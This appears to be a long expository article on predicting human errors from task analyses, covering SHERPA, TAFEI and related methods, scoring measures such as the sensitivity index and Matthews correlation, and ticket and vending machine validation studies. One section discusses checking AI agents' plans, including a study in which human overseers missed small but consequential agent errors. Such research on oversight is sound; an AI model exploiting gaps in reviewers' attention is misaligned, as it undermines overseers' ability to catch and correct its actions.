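# Reliability and Validity of Human Error Prediction: How Well Analysts Foresee Errors and How Far They Agree

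## How errors are predicted from a task description

Human error identification (HEI) covers any method for listing in advance the errors that people could make in a task. Several of the best-known methods come from the nuclear and petrochemical industries, where waiting for accidents to reveal a procedure's weak points would be too harmful. Analysts have since applied them to ticket machines, car radios, airliner cockpits and surgical operations. An analyst can apply such a method without watching anyone work, using only a description of the task and some knowledge of the equipment, so the analysis can be done before a device is built.

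The approach assumes that equipment and procedures make particular errors likely. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber illustrate this with a problem the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated in the 1940s: why pilots often retracted the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to retract the flaps. The designer had put identical toggle switches for the gear and flaps side by side. Anyone who knew the layout and the landing procedure could have predicted the error. In Stanton and Baber's general method, the analyst defines the actions that people need to perform, then indicates how those actions might fail. The aim is to find the most likely or most annoying errors, not necessarily all of them.

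### Hierarchical task analysis

Many HEI methods start from a hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which breaks a task into goals, sub-goals and single steps. John Annett and colleagues developed HTA in the 1960s to train process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries, because the older time-and-motion methods worked poorly for largely mental work. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) explains that the analyst starts with what the task should achieve rather than a list of movements, then splits this main goal into sub-goals and splits those again. Each unit, or operation, has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows success. A plan at each level gives the order of the operations. It may be a fixed sequence, a rule of choice ("if x, do this; if y, do that") or an instruction to do two things at once.

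An analyst could keep splitting operations forever, so the analysis needs a rule for when to stop. Annett's general rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptably low. Analysts often have to estimate both numbers, so they judge where errors matter before they start predicting them. An operation they leave whole gets a single entry in the later analysis, however many slips it could contain.

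HTA also takes skill. Annett describes an experiment in which students learned the main features of the method and then analysed painting a door or making a cup of tea. They did poorly, especially at building an adequate hierarchy, and better training reduced the problem but did not remove it. Annett concedes that there is little direct evidence of HTA's own reliability and validity. Validation studies of error prediction tend to avoid this difficulty by giving analysts a finished HTA, as Harris, Stanton and colleagues did in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck* and Stanton and Baber did in *Validating TAFEI*. Figures from such studies therefore cover only predicting errors from a given HTA, and leave out any differences that would arise if each analyst first had to break the task down alone.

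### SHERPA

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), also known as Predictive Human Error Analysis (PHEA), takes each bottom-level step of the HTA in turn. David Embrey presented it in 1986 at a meeting on nuclear power. The analyst first classes the step as one of five types of behaviour. Each type has its own list of error modes, which are general ways in which a step of that type can fail. There are 24 in all, with the codes that *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, a study of a surgical procedure on the windpipe, also uses:

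| Type of step | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action (A1–A10) | Pressing a button | Too long or too short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong action on wrong object |
| Retrieval (R1–R3) | Reading a value from a screen | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
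| Checking (C1–C6) | Carrying out a procedural check | Omitted; incomplete; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; mistimed; wrong check on wrong object |
| Selection (S1–S2) | Choosing one alternative over another | Omitted; wrong selection |
| Communication (I1–I3) | Talking to another party | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |

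The analyst then goes through the error modes for that type and keeps those that are credible at this step. For each one, the analyst describes what would happen, notes the consequence, and records the step at which the person could still correct the error, or "none". The analyst then rates the error's probability and its criticality (how serious it would be) as low, medium or high, and suggests a remedy, usually a change to the design.

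Harris and colleagues applied the procedure to an automatic landing in a modern airliner, during which the autopilot flies the approach and the crew set its targets on a panel. Their HTA had some 22 subtasks. At step 3.2.2 the pilot dials in a new airspeed with the speed knob. This is an action, so ten error modes apply, and the published extract shows two of them:

| | Wrong direction (A3) | Right action on wrong object (A6) |
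|---|---|---|
| Error | Pilot turns the speed knob the wrong way | Pilot dials the airspeed with the heading knob |
| Consequence | Aircraft speeds up instead of slowing down | Autopilot tries to change course to the number entered, and the aircraft leaves the glideslope |
| Recovery | At step 3.2.1 | Immediate |
| Probability | Medium | Medium |
| Criticality | Medium | High |
| Remedy | Clearer labels; a sound that signals increase or decrease | Better labels; more distance between the controls |

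The second error is more serious because the heading knob accepts the number and gives no warning. A pilot who wants 150 knots instead sets a compass heading of 150 degrees, and the aircraft turns away from the glideslope, the descent path to the runway. Using the same ten modes, an analyst would also ask whether the pilot might forget to set the speed, set it too late or turn the knob too far. "Misaligned" has no obvious meaning for a rotary knob, so an analyst could reasonably drop it.

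### TAFEI and other methods

Task Analysis For Error Identification (TAFEI) adds a model of the device to the model of the person. The analyst draws up a hierarchical task analysis (HTA), then a diagram of every state the device can be in, and then a table with those states as both rows and columns. Each cell represents a move from one state to another, which the analyst marks as impossible, legal (possible and on the way to the goal) or illegal (possible but unwanted). The illegal moves are the predicted errors. With a simple electric kettle, going from "empty" straight to "heating" is illegal, and a designer could remove the error by making that move impossible. Stanton and Baber call SHERPA divergent because it attaches up to ten error modes to each action, and TAFEI convergent because the device's states limit what the analyst can list. TAFEI suits tasks in which one person works through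 discrete steps on one device better than it suits continuous or overlapping activities.

Human error HAZOP adapts the hazard and operability study of chemical engineering. Analysts apply guide words such as "not done", "later than" or "repeated" to each step and ask whether the deviation could happen. The Human Error Identification in Systems Tool (HEIST) uses prepared questions about the step and the conditions around it, which link possible errors to their causes. Stanton, Harris and colleagues describe the Human Error Template (HET) in *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit*. HET applies one list of 12 error modes to every cockpit step without classifying the step first. If the analyst rates an error high on both likelihood and consequences, that part of the interface fails the assessment.

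### What counts as credible

All of these methods depend on the analyst's judgement. In SHERPA this is most visible in deciding which errors are "credible". Harris and colleagues define a credible error as one that the analyst judges to be possible, while Stanton and Baber, in *Error by design*, leave the decision to a subject-matter expert. Neither definition sets a probability below which an error should be excluded. Nearly every error is possible in the literal sense, since a pilot can physically turn any knob the wrong way. If the analyst keeps only the errors that seem likely, the list will be shorter but will probably miss some that people really make.

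Stanton and Baber liken this choice to a shift of criterion in signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise. Two analysts may be equally good at telling real errors from imaginary ones and still produce lists of very different lengths, because one needs more convincing before listing an error. In their view, how well an analyst tells real errors from imaginary ones depends on knowledge of both the domain and the method, and either is of little use alone.

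The analyst makes the same yes-or-no judgement about whether an error could occur when using the guide words of HAZOP, the questions of HEIST or the error modes of HET. In TAFEI, part of the judgement comes earlier, when the analyst must list every state of the device. If the analyst omits a state, the analysis also misses the errors that lead into it and out of it.

Analysts also use judgement before and after they decide which errors are credible. *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, a study of a common hand operation, gives completing the World Health Organization's "sign-out" checklist as an example of retrieval and completing its "time-out" checklist as an example of communication. Both are team checks from the same surgical safety form, and another analyst might well have classed both as checking. The class determines which error modes the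 analyst then considers, so a disagreement about the class affects the predictions.

Studies also define the probability ratings differently. For Harris and colleagues, a medium probability means that the error "has occurred once or twice". That definition fits the heading-knob error poorly, since 78% of the pilots they surveyed said they had made it. In the carpal tunnel study, medium means between one in 1,000 and one in 100. *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* defines it as "occasionally occurs". A medium in one SHERPA table is therefore not comparable to a medium in another.

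Some teams resolve differences of judgement through discussion. Five surgeons carried out the carpal tunnel analysis together and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. This may well improve the result, but the single list it produces doesn't show how far the surgeons would have agreed had they worked alone.

### Reliability and validity

Because the results of an HEI method depend so much on the analyst, researchers assess its validity and reliability, as psychologists do for aptitude tests. *Validity* is how well the predictions match an outside standard, either observed errors or an expert's analysis. *Test-retest reliability* is how far the same analyst gives the same result on a second occasion, say a month later. *Inter-analyst agreement* is how far different analysts predict the same errors for the same task. High test-retest reliability does not imply high inter-analyst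 agreement, because analysts can each be consistent over time and still disagree with one another.

Reliability does not ensure validity. Analysts who predicted only that each step would be omitted would produce identical lists every time, but would miss every other kind of error. Low reliability, however, limits validity. If two analysts produce different lists for the same task, at least one list must differ from the errors people make, and the more the lists differ, the less well both can match those errors. In psychometrics, the theory of mental testing, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability when both are correlations. A reliability of 0.5 thus caps validity at about 0.71.

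Before researchers took up such measures, methods often gained their reputation on weaker grounds. Stanton and Baber reject three of these in *Error by design*: user opinion, face validity and popularity. Relying on user opinion assumes that people who apply a method can tell whether it works. Their opinions also depend on their previous experience, and the surveys that collected them were often very small. Face validity means only that a method looks as though it should predict errors, and popularity may reflect what analysts are used to. Annett uses a similar argument to popularity for HTA, suggesting that perhaps the best evidence of its value is its continued use over 30 years. This use suggests that practitioners find HTA helpful, but it cannot show that two of them would produce the same hierarchy.

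Stanton and Baber also criticise heuristic evaluation, in which a few assessors judge a product against general design principles. Its supporters say that five to eight assessors can find up to 80% of usability problems, but Stanton and Baber point out that this means 80% of the problems found by the technique itself, or by an expert using the same kind of technique. They wanted a standard independent of the method, so they observed people using the device. Comparing predictions with such observations gives the sensitivity index, a score that rises when an analyst predicts errors that occurred and falls when the analyst predicts errors that did not.

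### Checklists for the plans of AI agents

The same questions now arise for AI agents, which use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser. A reviewer can check the steps of an agent's plan for likely errors before the agent acts on it. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews the plan for three known planning errors: failing to verify an answer against every condition of the task, choosing an ineffective tool, and checking content only superficially. The agent then revises the plan. Wang and colleagues derived the list from tasks at which an agent had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so it is based more firmly on observed failures than a general list of error modes is. It is also much shorter than SHERPA's list, but the reviewer still has to judge whether a given plan shows one of the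 three errors.

In other systems, people review the agent's plan. *Osprey* (2025) presents a system for operating a particle accelerator in which the agent writes out a complete plan, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything runs. The number of bad steps such reviewers catch has to be measured, because their own impression is a poor guide to it. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a detailed display of the steps an agent had taken missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

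## Scoring predictions against errors that occurred

To measure how well an analyst predicts errors, a researcher needs two lists besides the analyst's own. One is the observed-error list, which holds the errors that people really made. The other holds every error that the analyst could have predicted for the task. Each possible error then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Someone made the error | Nobody made the error |
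|---|---|---|
| Analyst predicted it | Hit | False alarm |
| Analyst did not predict it | Miss | Correct rejection |

Each kind of error counts once in this grid, however often it occurs. If forty people press the wrong button on a vending machine and one person walks off without the change, the observed-error list has two entries. An analyst who predicted only the wrong button gets one hit and one miss, even though that prediction covers 40 of the 41 errors.

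Some studies use other names for the cells. Harris and colleagues call a miss a type I error and a false alarm a type II error. Statisticians normally use these terms the other way round. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a study in which 30 safety practitioners analysed a fatal road collision, follows the statisticians' usage.

### The sensitivity index

Two rates summarise the grid. The hit rate is the share of observed errors that the analyst predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of unobserved possible errors that the analyst predicted. The sensitivity index (SI) combines them:

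SI = [hits / (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)] / 2

Stanton and Baber take the formula for the index from a 1998 paper by Stanton and Stevenage, and Harris and colleagues use it too. Harris and colleagues describe the index as the mean of the hit rate and the false alarm rate, which would give analysts higher scores for raising more false alarms. But their printed formula averages the hit rate with one minus the false alarm rate, and they calculated their scores with that formula.

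Machine learning researchers call the same quantity balanced accuracy. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, define it as the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a classifier gets right. In error prediction, the positive cases are the observed errors and the negative cases are the possible errors that nobody made.

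The index runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and lower scores are worse. An analyst who tosses a coin for each entry scores 0.5 on average. An analyst who predicts nothing has a hit rate of 0 and a false alarm rate of 0, and so also scores (0 + 1 − 0) / 2 = 0.5. Predicting every possible error gives the same score, because both rates are then 1.

Doubling the index and subtracting one gives a scale on which guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Chicco and colleagues explain this scale, known as bookmaker informedness, with unprepared students who copy some of the correct answers in a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. A student who copies 25% of the answers scores 0.25 on average, and one who copies 75% scores 0.75, whatever the proportion of "yes" answers. An SI of 0.74 becomes only 0.48 on this scale, the score expected from someone who knows the answer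 for just under half of the possible errors and guesses the others.

### Two analysts with the same score

Very different analyses can have the same SI. Suppose a task has 80 possible errors and people make 10 of them. Analyst A predicts 5 of those 10 and 2 errors that don't occur, while Analyst B predicts 9 of the 10 and 30 that don't occur.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 9 |
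| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 2 | 30 |
| Correct rejections | 68 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 3% | 43% |
| Share of predictions that came true | 71% | 23% |
| SI | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Analyst A misses five of the 10 real errors and analyst B misses one, yet their SI is identical because the hit rate and the false alarm rate have different denominators. Each extra hit raises the hit rate by 1/10, while each extra false alarm raises the false alarm rate by 1/70, because there are 70 errors that nobody made. One hit therefore offsets exactly seven false alarms, so B's 28 extra false alarms cancel out B's four extra hits.

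This exchange rate of seven to one is a by-product of the make-up of the list, and on another task it might be three to one or twenty to one. In practice, B's analysis is better if missing an error is more than seven times as bad as looking into a false alarm, and A's is better if it is less than seven times as bad. Harris and colleagues consider more false alarms perfectly acceptable in a safety-critical industry, provided that the hit rate rises too. Stanton and Baber, writing about consumer products in *Error by design*, worry that an analyst who raises too many false alarms will lose credibility. Both positions are reasonable for their own setting, but the SI cannot reflect the difference between them. It also gives every error the same weight, so missing a harmless slip lowers an analyst's score as much as missing an error that could bring down an aircraft.

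The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) does separate the two analysts. It is the correlation between what the analyst predicted and what occurred:

MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for guessing. For analyst A it is (5 × 68 − 2 × 5) / √(7 × 10 × 70 × 73), or 330 / 598, which is about 0.55. For analyst B it is (9 × 40 − 30 × 1) / √(39 × 10 × 70 × 41), or 330 / 1,058, which is about 0.31. The numerators are equal because the analysts have the same SI. The denominators differ because A made 7 predictions and B made 39.

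Chicco and colleagues favour the MCC because it is high only when four separate rates are high. Two are the rates in the SI, and the other two are the share of predictions that came true and the share of unpredicted errors that did not occur. B does badly on the share of predictions that came true, which is less than one in four. For similar reasons, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports the coefficient alongside the hit rate and false alarm rate, each of which uses only two of the four cells. That study treats 0.2 as a weak correlation, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

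A also scores higher on d′, the traditional measure in signal detection theory, by 1.90 to 1.46. This measure is the distance between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after each is converted into a position on a normal curve. Outside ergonomics, "sensitivity index" usually means d′, and in medicine "sensitivity" alone means the hit rate. Figures for "sensitivity" in different papers may therefore measure different things.

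A weakness of the MCC is that it depends on how common real errors are in the list. Chicco and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right about 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones. Its MCC is 0.6 when half of the cases are positive, but 0.3 when 5% are. They advise against using the MCC to compare results from different datasets and recommend bookmaker informedness instead. In error prediction, the share of real errors depends on how the researcher drew up the list and how long the task was observed. An MCC of 0.4 for a ticket machine and 0.3 for a cockpit therefore does not show that the ticket machine analysis was better.

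A higher MCC also doesn't make A's analysis more useful to someone who must not overlook an error. Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that any single figure loses information, because the two rates and the share of positive cases all matter. If a study reports all four counts, readers can calculate the measure that suits their purpose and choose their own weights for misses and false alarms.

### Counting correct rejections

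A hit is a predicted error that occurred, a false alarm is a predicted error that did not, and a miss is an observed error that the analyst did not predict. Correct rejections are possible errors that were neither predicted nor observed, so there is no record of them to count. Researchers calculate their number by subtracting the hits, misses and false alarms from a theoretical maximum, which is the total number of errors an analyst could have predicted.

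*Validating TAFEI* uses the number of cells in the table of moves between device states as the maximum, and the average counts for the vending machine add up to 78. An analyst who understands the method is unlikely to predict impossible or legal moves as errors. If the 78 include these moves, some of the correct rejections took almost no judgement.

A researcher using SHERPA could instead multiply the number of steps of each type by the number of error modes for that type. The total would include entries that most analysts would dismiss, such as "misaligned" for a rotary knob, and each such entry lowers the false alarm rate. The table below shows what happens to the scores of analysts A and B when their predictions stay the same but a researcher adds errors to the list that nobody makes and neither analyst predicts.

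| Possible errors on the list | A: false alarm rate | A: SI | A: MCC | B: false alarm rate | B: SI | B: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3% | 0.74 | 0.55 | 43% | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 160 | 1% | 0.74 | 0.58 | 20% | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 0.3% | 0.75 | 0.59 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.44 |

With 800 possible errors, B looks like an outstanding analyst, although B still raises 30 false alarms for 9 hits. As the list of possible errors grows further, the false alarm rate approaches zero and the SI approaches (1 + hit rate) / 2. The SI then depends only on the hit rate, so B could add dozens of false alarms with almost no effect on its SI. The MCC also rises, but less, and A still scores higher than B on it. B's MCC approaches a limit of 0.46 because the MCC still depends on the share of B's predictions that came true.

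A finer list improves the rates when most of the extra entries are ones that nobody would think of predicting. This is likely when a researcher applies a fixed set of error modes to a long list of simple steps. If the researcher instead split every entry in two, so that each false alarm became two and each correct rejection became two, the rates would not change.

The choice of maximum also affects comparisons between methods and within a single study. Stanton and Baber compare a false alarm rate of around 20% for SHERPA with about 3% for TAFEI. The denominators alone do not explain this difference, because the average number of false alarms was also higher with SHERPA (15.4) than with TAFEI (1.5). In the flight-deck study, the grid for all analysts together has 240 entries, while nearly all the grids for single analysts have 373. The group and individual scores are therefore based on different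 lists, and a reader cannot tell from the scores alone how much the group gained by combining its predictions.

In some study designs, the false alarm rate stays low however inconsistent the analyst is. One exercise in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* asked practitioners to assign each of 37 factors behind the collision to one of eight levels, on two occasions a month apart. For each factor, the researchers recorded one hit and seven correct rejections if the practitioner chose the same level both times, and one false alarm, one miss and six correct rejections if the level changed. A practitioner who changed the level of every factor would therefore have a false alarm rate of one in seven, or 14%, and the study treats anything under 20% as acceptable. The same practitioner would have a hit rate of zero and a slightly negative MCC, so those two measures would reveal the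 inconsistency.

Researchers can count hits, misses and false alarms without setting a theoretical maximum number of errors. The hit rate and the share of predictions that came true use only these counts, so adding implausible errors to the list of possible errors cannot improve either measure.

### Where the list of observed errors comes from

All of these measures also assume that the list of observed errors is right. If the list omits an error that people make, predicting that error counts as a false alarm instead of a hit, and overlooking it counts as a correct rejection instead of a miss. Researchers have built such lists in four main ways.

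Watching people use the device gives the most direct evidence. Stanton and Baber's observers watched 75 purchases at the vending machine without the users' knowledge, and identified errors by combining what they saw with interviews. They needed the interviews because observers can see actions but not intentions. Pressing the button for one chocolate bar is an error only if the customer wanted a different one. However, customers may not remember a brief slip or may not want to admit it.

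Observation is also slow. Baber and Stanton (1996), in *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, compared predictions with what people did at a ticket machine and found that the prediction methods took far less time than observation to reach comparable performance. Observers sampled more than 300 transactions, spread over 24 hours of station time. Checking predictions this way requires a finished device that many people use where observers can watch them. Observation therefore cannot test predictions about a machine that is still being designed, which is when predictions are most useful. It also works poorly for rare errors.

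Surveying practitioners covers far more experience than observing them. Harris and colleagues sent pilots a 70-question survey about the flight-deck interface. For each error, pilots answered whether they had made it themselves and whether they knew of a colleague who had. The 46 pilots who replied had an average of 1,185 hours on the aircraft type, or roughly 54,000 hours in total. However, the answers depend on memory and honesty, pilots cannot report errors they never noticed, and reports about colleagues are second-hand. Pilots also reported only whether an error had ever happened, so an error that one pilot made once is listed alongside errors that most pilots make.

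A less obvious problem is that the questionnaire and the predictions had a common origin. Harris and colleagues drew many of their questions from the HTA of the approach and landing, and the analysts also worked from an HTA of this task. If the HTA left out part of the pilots' work, the analysts would probably not predict errors there, and the questionnaire would probably not ask about them. These errors would then never count as misses, which would make the hit rate too high. To reduce this risk, the researchers added questions based on observation flights and interviews, left space for other errors, and followed up pilots' comments. But people tick a box more readily than they describe an error from memory, so the reported errors probably still lean towards those the HTA suggested.

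Accident reports record errors with serious consequences, which are the ones analysts most want to predict. Harris and colleagues decided against using them because accidents are very infrequent and investigators seldom record the small errors at the controls that may have contributed. Incident reports are more plentiful but have even less detail about how pilots used their equipment. An accident report also describes only one course of events, so pilots may still have made a predicted error on many uneventful flights even if the report does not mention it. Accident reports can therefore confirm hits and expose misses, but analysts cannot use them to count false alarms reliably. Hindsight is also a risk, because analysts may have heard about a well-known accident, and whoever breaks down the task afterwards knows which step went wrong.

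When researchers have no record of real errors, they can use an expert's analysis as the standard. This is quick, and it suits a trainer who wants to know whether students apply a method as their teacher does. But it measures agreement with the expert, who may be wrong. Suppose a task has 80 possible errors, of which 10 really occur, and an expert lists 8 of those 10 along with 4 that nobody makes. A student who copies this list has an SI of 1. A student who predicts exactly the 10 real errors gets 8 hits, 4 misses and 2 false alarms, and has an SI of 0.82. The second student scores lower only because the expert made six mistakes. Stanton and Baber's objection to heuristic evaluation applies here too, and it is strongest when the expert and the student use the same method, because both are then likely to miss the errors that the method does not cover.

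### Errors too rare to observe

Even careful observers miss errors that seldom happen. If an error has a chance p of occurring each time someone uses a device, the chance that nobody makes it in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. An error with a 1% chance per use has a 47% chance (0.99⁷⁵) of not occurring in 75 uses and a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of not occurring in 300.

| Chance of the error per use | Not seen in 20 uses | Not seen in 75 uses | Not seen in 300 uses |
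|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 93% | 74% |

Observers who watch 75 uses will thus see nearly all the errors that happen once in ten or twenty uses, about half of those that happen once in a hundred, and very few of those that happen once in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand error, they would have to watch about 3,000 uses. Most errors in the carpal tunnel surgeons' medium band, between one in 1,000 and one in 100, would be absent from a record of 75 operations, so predictions of them would be counted as false alarms. The calculation assumes that each use is independent. If the 75 uses come from the same few people, they reveal even less, because some errors are made only by certain users, who may not be among those observed.

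Some false alarms are therefore possible errors that nobody made while the observers were there. At the vending machine, a prediction that a customer would fail to pick up the item counted as a false alarm because customers picked it up in all 75 observed purchases, though a later customer could plausibly have failed to.

Rare errors can also change which analyst scores higher. Suppose that observers go back to the task that analysts A and B assessed and watch it for much longer, and that 5 of the 30 errors counted as B's false alarms now occur. A had predicted none of these. There are now 15 real errors, of which B predicted 14 and A predicted 5. B's SI rises from 0.74 to 0.77, while A's falls from 0.74 to 0.65. A had a clear lead on the MCC, but the two are now almost level, at 0.42 for A and 0.43 for B. Short observation periods favour cautious analysts, because some of the bolder analysts'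 correct predictions are counted as false alarms and some of the cautious analysts' misses go undetected.

Stanton and Baber conclude that 75 purchases at the vending machine were enough to show all the error types that a larger sample was likely to contain. They base this on the ticket machine study, in which observers watched more than 300 transactions. In that study, 90% of the error types appeared within the first 20 transactions, and no new type appeared after 75.

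The finding is some evidence about the ticket machine itself, which probably had few errors with a chance of about 1% per use. Such an error has a 42% chance of first appearing between the 76th and the 300th use. If there had been five such errors, the chance that none would first appear in that interval would be only about 6%. The evidence is much weaker for rarer errors. With five errors that each have a 0.1% chance per use, observers would see no new type in that interval 36% of the time. The machine could therefore have had a fair number of errors that happen about once in a thousand transactions, and a busy underground network reaches that many transactions quickly.

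The number of new types also depends on how broadly the observers define a type. Stanton and Baber reported 15 error types associated with buying a ticket. If "wrong button" is a single type, it counts as new only once, however many different buttons people press by mistake. An observer with a finer classification might have kept finding new errors well after the 75th transaction. For the comparison to be fair, analysts have to use the same broad categories, which are easier to predict.

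Applying the figure of 75 to another machine is harder to justify, because how soon new errors stop appearing depends on how often people make each error, and this differs between devices. An error needs a chance of about 11% per use to have a 90% chance of appearing within 20 uses. Error types appeared quickly at the ticket machine, which suggests that most of them were very common, as one might expect when hurried passengers use a confusing public machine. Trained operators make most errors far less often, so 75 observations of a hospital procedure or an aircraft landing might reveal only a small share of the possible errors.

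Researchers can at least state how common an unobserved error could be. If nobody makes a given error in 75 independent uses, they can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 4% per use. After 300 uses, the limit is about 1%. An error with a 4% probability would occur about 40 times in a thousand purchases, so its absence from 75 purchases is a weak reason to mark a prediction as wrong. Researchers could also ask experts whether each unconfirmed prediction is credible, and leave the credible ones out of the false alarm count. This avoids penalizing analysts for predicting rare but real errors, but it makes the score depend again on expert opinion, which the observations were supposed to replace.

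## Ticket and vending machine studies

Much of the evidence on error prediction comes from studies of machines that sell train tickets and chocolate bars. These machines are suitable because members of the public use them all day, each purchase has a clear beginning and end, and an observer can stand nearby without disturbing anyone. Researchers have used them to test SHERPA and TAFEI as applied by two experts and by students who had just learned the methods.

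### Two experts at a ticket machine

Baber and Stanton (1996) used both TAFEI and SHERPA to predict errors at London Underground ticket machines, then compared each list of predictions with the errors in observed purchases.

Many passengers made errors because they expected the ticket machine to work like another machine. *Task Analysis for Error Identification*, a book chapter by Baber and Stanton that introduces TAFEI, describes a common error in which passengers tried to put their money in first, as they would at a confectionery machine. The designers had apparently assumed that people would behave as they do at a ticket office, where they ask for the ticket and then pay. Passengers also made errors about the machine's mode. A display about a metre above each machine showed whether it gave change, took exact money only or was closed, but *Rewritable Routines in Human Interaction with Public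 Technology*, also by Baber and Stanton, reports that passengers tended to treat every machine as if it gave change. TAFEI can expose both kinds of error because the analyst must write down what the machine is waiting for in each state and then ask what else a person could do at that point.

Published accounts of the results disagree. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber refer to 15 types of error in buying a ticket. Observers saw all 10 of the types that analysts predicted with TAFEI, and nine of the 12 they predicted with SHERPA. In *Task Analysis for Error Identification*, a review article with the same main title as the chapter, Baber and Stanton treat all 15 types as observed and put the accuracy of TAFEI at 67% (10 of 15) and that of SHERPA at 80% (12 of 15). But SHERPA's hit rate cannot be 80% if observers did not see three of the 12 predicted errors. For TAFEI, the paper on rewritable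 routines gives a figure of 80% of the observed errors, and Stanton and Baber put expert performance at 90% in *Validating TAFEI*.

Most of these figures fit together if observers saw only 12 types and the other three were SHERPA's false alarms. The hit rates on the two readings are:

| | Observers saw all 15 types | Observers saw 12 of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| TAFEI (10 hits, no false alarms) | 67% | 83% |
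| SHERPA (9 hits, 3 false alarms) | 60% | 75% |

If there were 12 observed types, TAFEI's hit rate is 0.83, close to the 80% in the paper on rewritable routines. Its SI is then (0.83 + 1) / 2, or 0.92, which may be the source of the 90%. On either reading, the experts did slightly better with TAFEI than with SHERPA. They missed between two and six error types, depending on the method and the reading.

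These are good results, but only two people produced them, and they knew the methods far better than an ordinary analyst would. The review describes the TAFEI analysts as the method's developers. Baber had also co-written the 1994 report on the observations, so the analysts may have known some of the passengers' errors when they made their predictions.

According to Baber and Stanton, an evaluation of the ticket machines led to a proposed design with fewer options at each step, and a touch-screen machine based on that design later went into use throughout the Underground. The evaluation combined TAFEI with field observation, so it is hard to tell how much TAFEI's predictions contributed.

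*Error analysis of ticket vending machines* (1998) covers more machines and a longer period. Researchers briefly inspected three ticket machines at London underground and overground stations, using a method called Dialogue Error Analysis to predict errors. They then made lengthy observations in two phases five years apart. They had predicted much of the pattern of errors, and their categories accounted for most of the differences between machines and between phases, although some errors remained unattributed. They concluded that, for relatively simple interfaces, such an inspection is enough to identify and prioritize most problems.

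Ranking problems by priority is a harder test than listing them, and a designer with a limited budget needs to know which errors will be common. However, the observers used categories taken from the inspection. Errors that fit an existing category are easier to notice and record than those that don't, so the predictions probably looked somewhat better than they were. The flight-deck questionnaire had a similar weakness.

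### Students at a vending machine

Most people who use these methods did not invent them, so Stanton and his colleagues tested beginners. Students predicted what could go wrong when someone buys a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. The researchers scored each student's predictions against the errors in the 75 observed purchases.

In Stanton and Stevenage's 1998 SHERPA study, students did the analysis on three occasions, with average SIs of 0.76, 0.74 and 0.73. Their false alarm rate was about 20%. At that rate, an SI of 0.74 implies a hit rate of 68%, because (0.68 + 1 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.74. Baber and Stanton report the same hit rate for novices using SHERPA. The students thus predicted about six of the nine kinds of error that customers made.

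In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber compared 36 students who used TAFEI with 36 who had no method. Both groups attended a two-hour session on types of human error. The TAFEI group then had another hour of training, in which they followed a worked example and practised the method on a kettle. On average, the unaided students predicted 2.8 of the observed errors and the TAFEI students 4.3. If the method made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The two groups raised similar numbers of false alarms, averaging 1.8 and 1.5 respectively.

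How good 4.3 hits is depends on how many kinds of error there were to predict, and *Validating TAFEI* gives two answers. In the text, Stanton and Baber refer to 11 types and convert the averages into hit rates of 39% for TAFEI and 25% for unaided students. In their table, however, hits and misses add up to nine. The appendix also marks nine types as observed, and *Error by design* gives nine for the same number of purchases. The published SI of 0.73 follows from nine as well:

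(4.3 / 9 + 1 − 1.5 / 69) / 2 = 0.73

With 11 error types, it would have been 0.68. So there were almost certainly nine, which makes the hit rates 48% for TAFEI and 31% for unaided students.

The students with an SI of 0.73 thus missed more than half of the errors. Readers can easily mistake an SI for the share of errors predicted, and the researchers themselves may have done so. In the paper on rewritable routines, Baber and Stanton write that novices using TAFEI predicted around 70% of errors. The review gives an "accuracy" of 75% for Stanton and Stevenage's students using SHERPA. Both numbers are close to the published SIs and well above the hit rates.

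Baber and Stanton give two reasons why a method that misses half of the errors is still useful. Nobody can be sure of describing every error that people might make, so a method that captures some of them still helps. They also intend TAFEI as a quick check of early designs, before user trials begin. The second reason holds only if the trials take place, because they give the designer another chance to find what the analyst missed, so it does not support relying on the prediction as the last check.

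### Many false alarms or few

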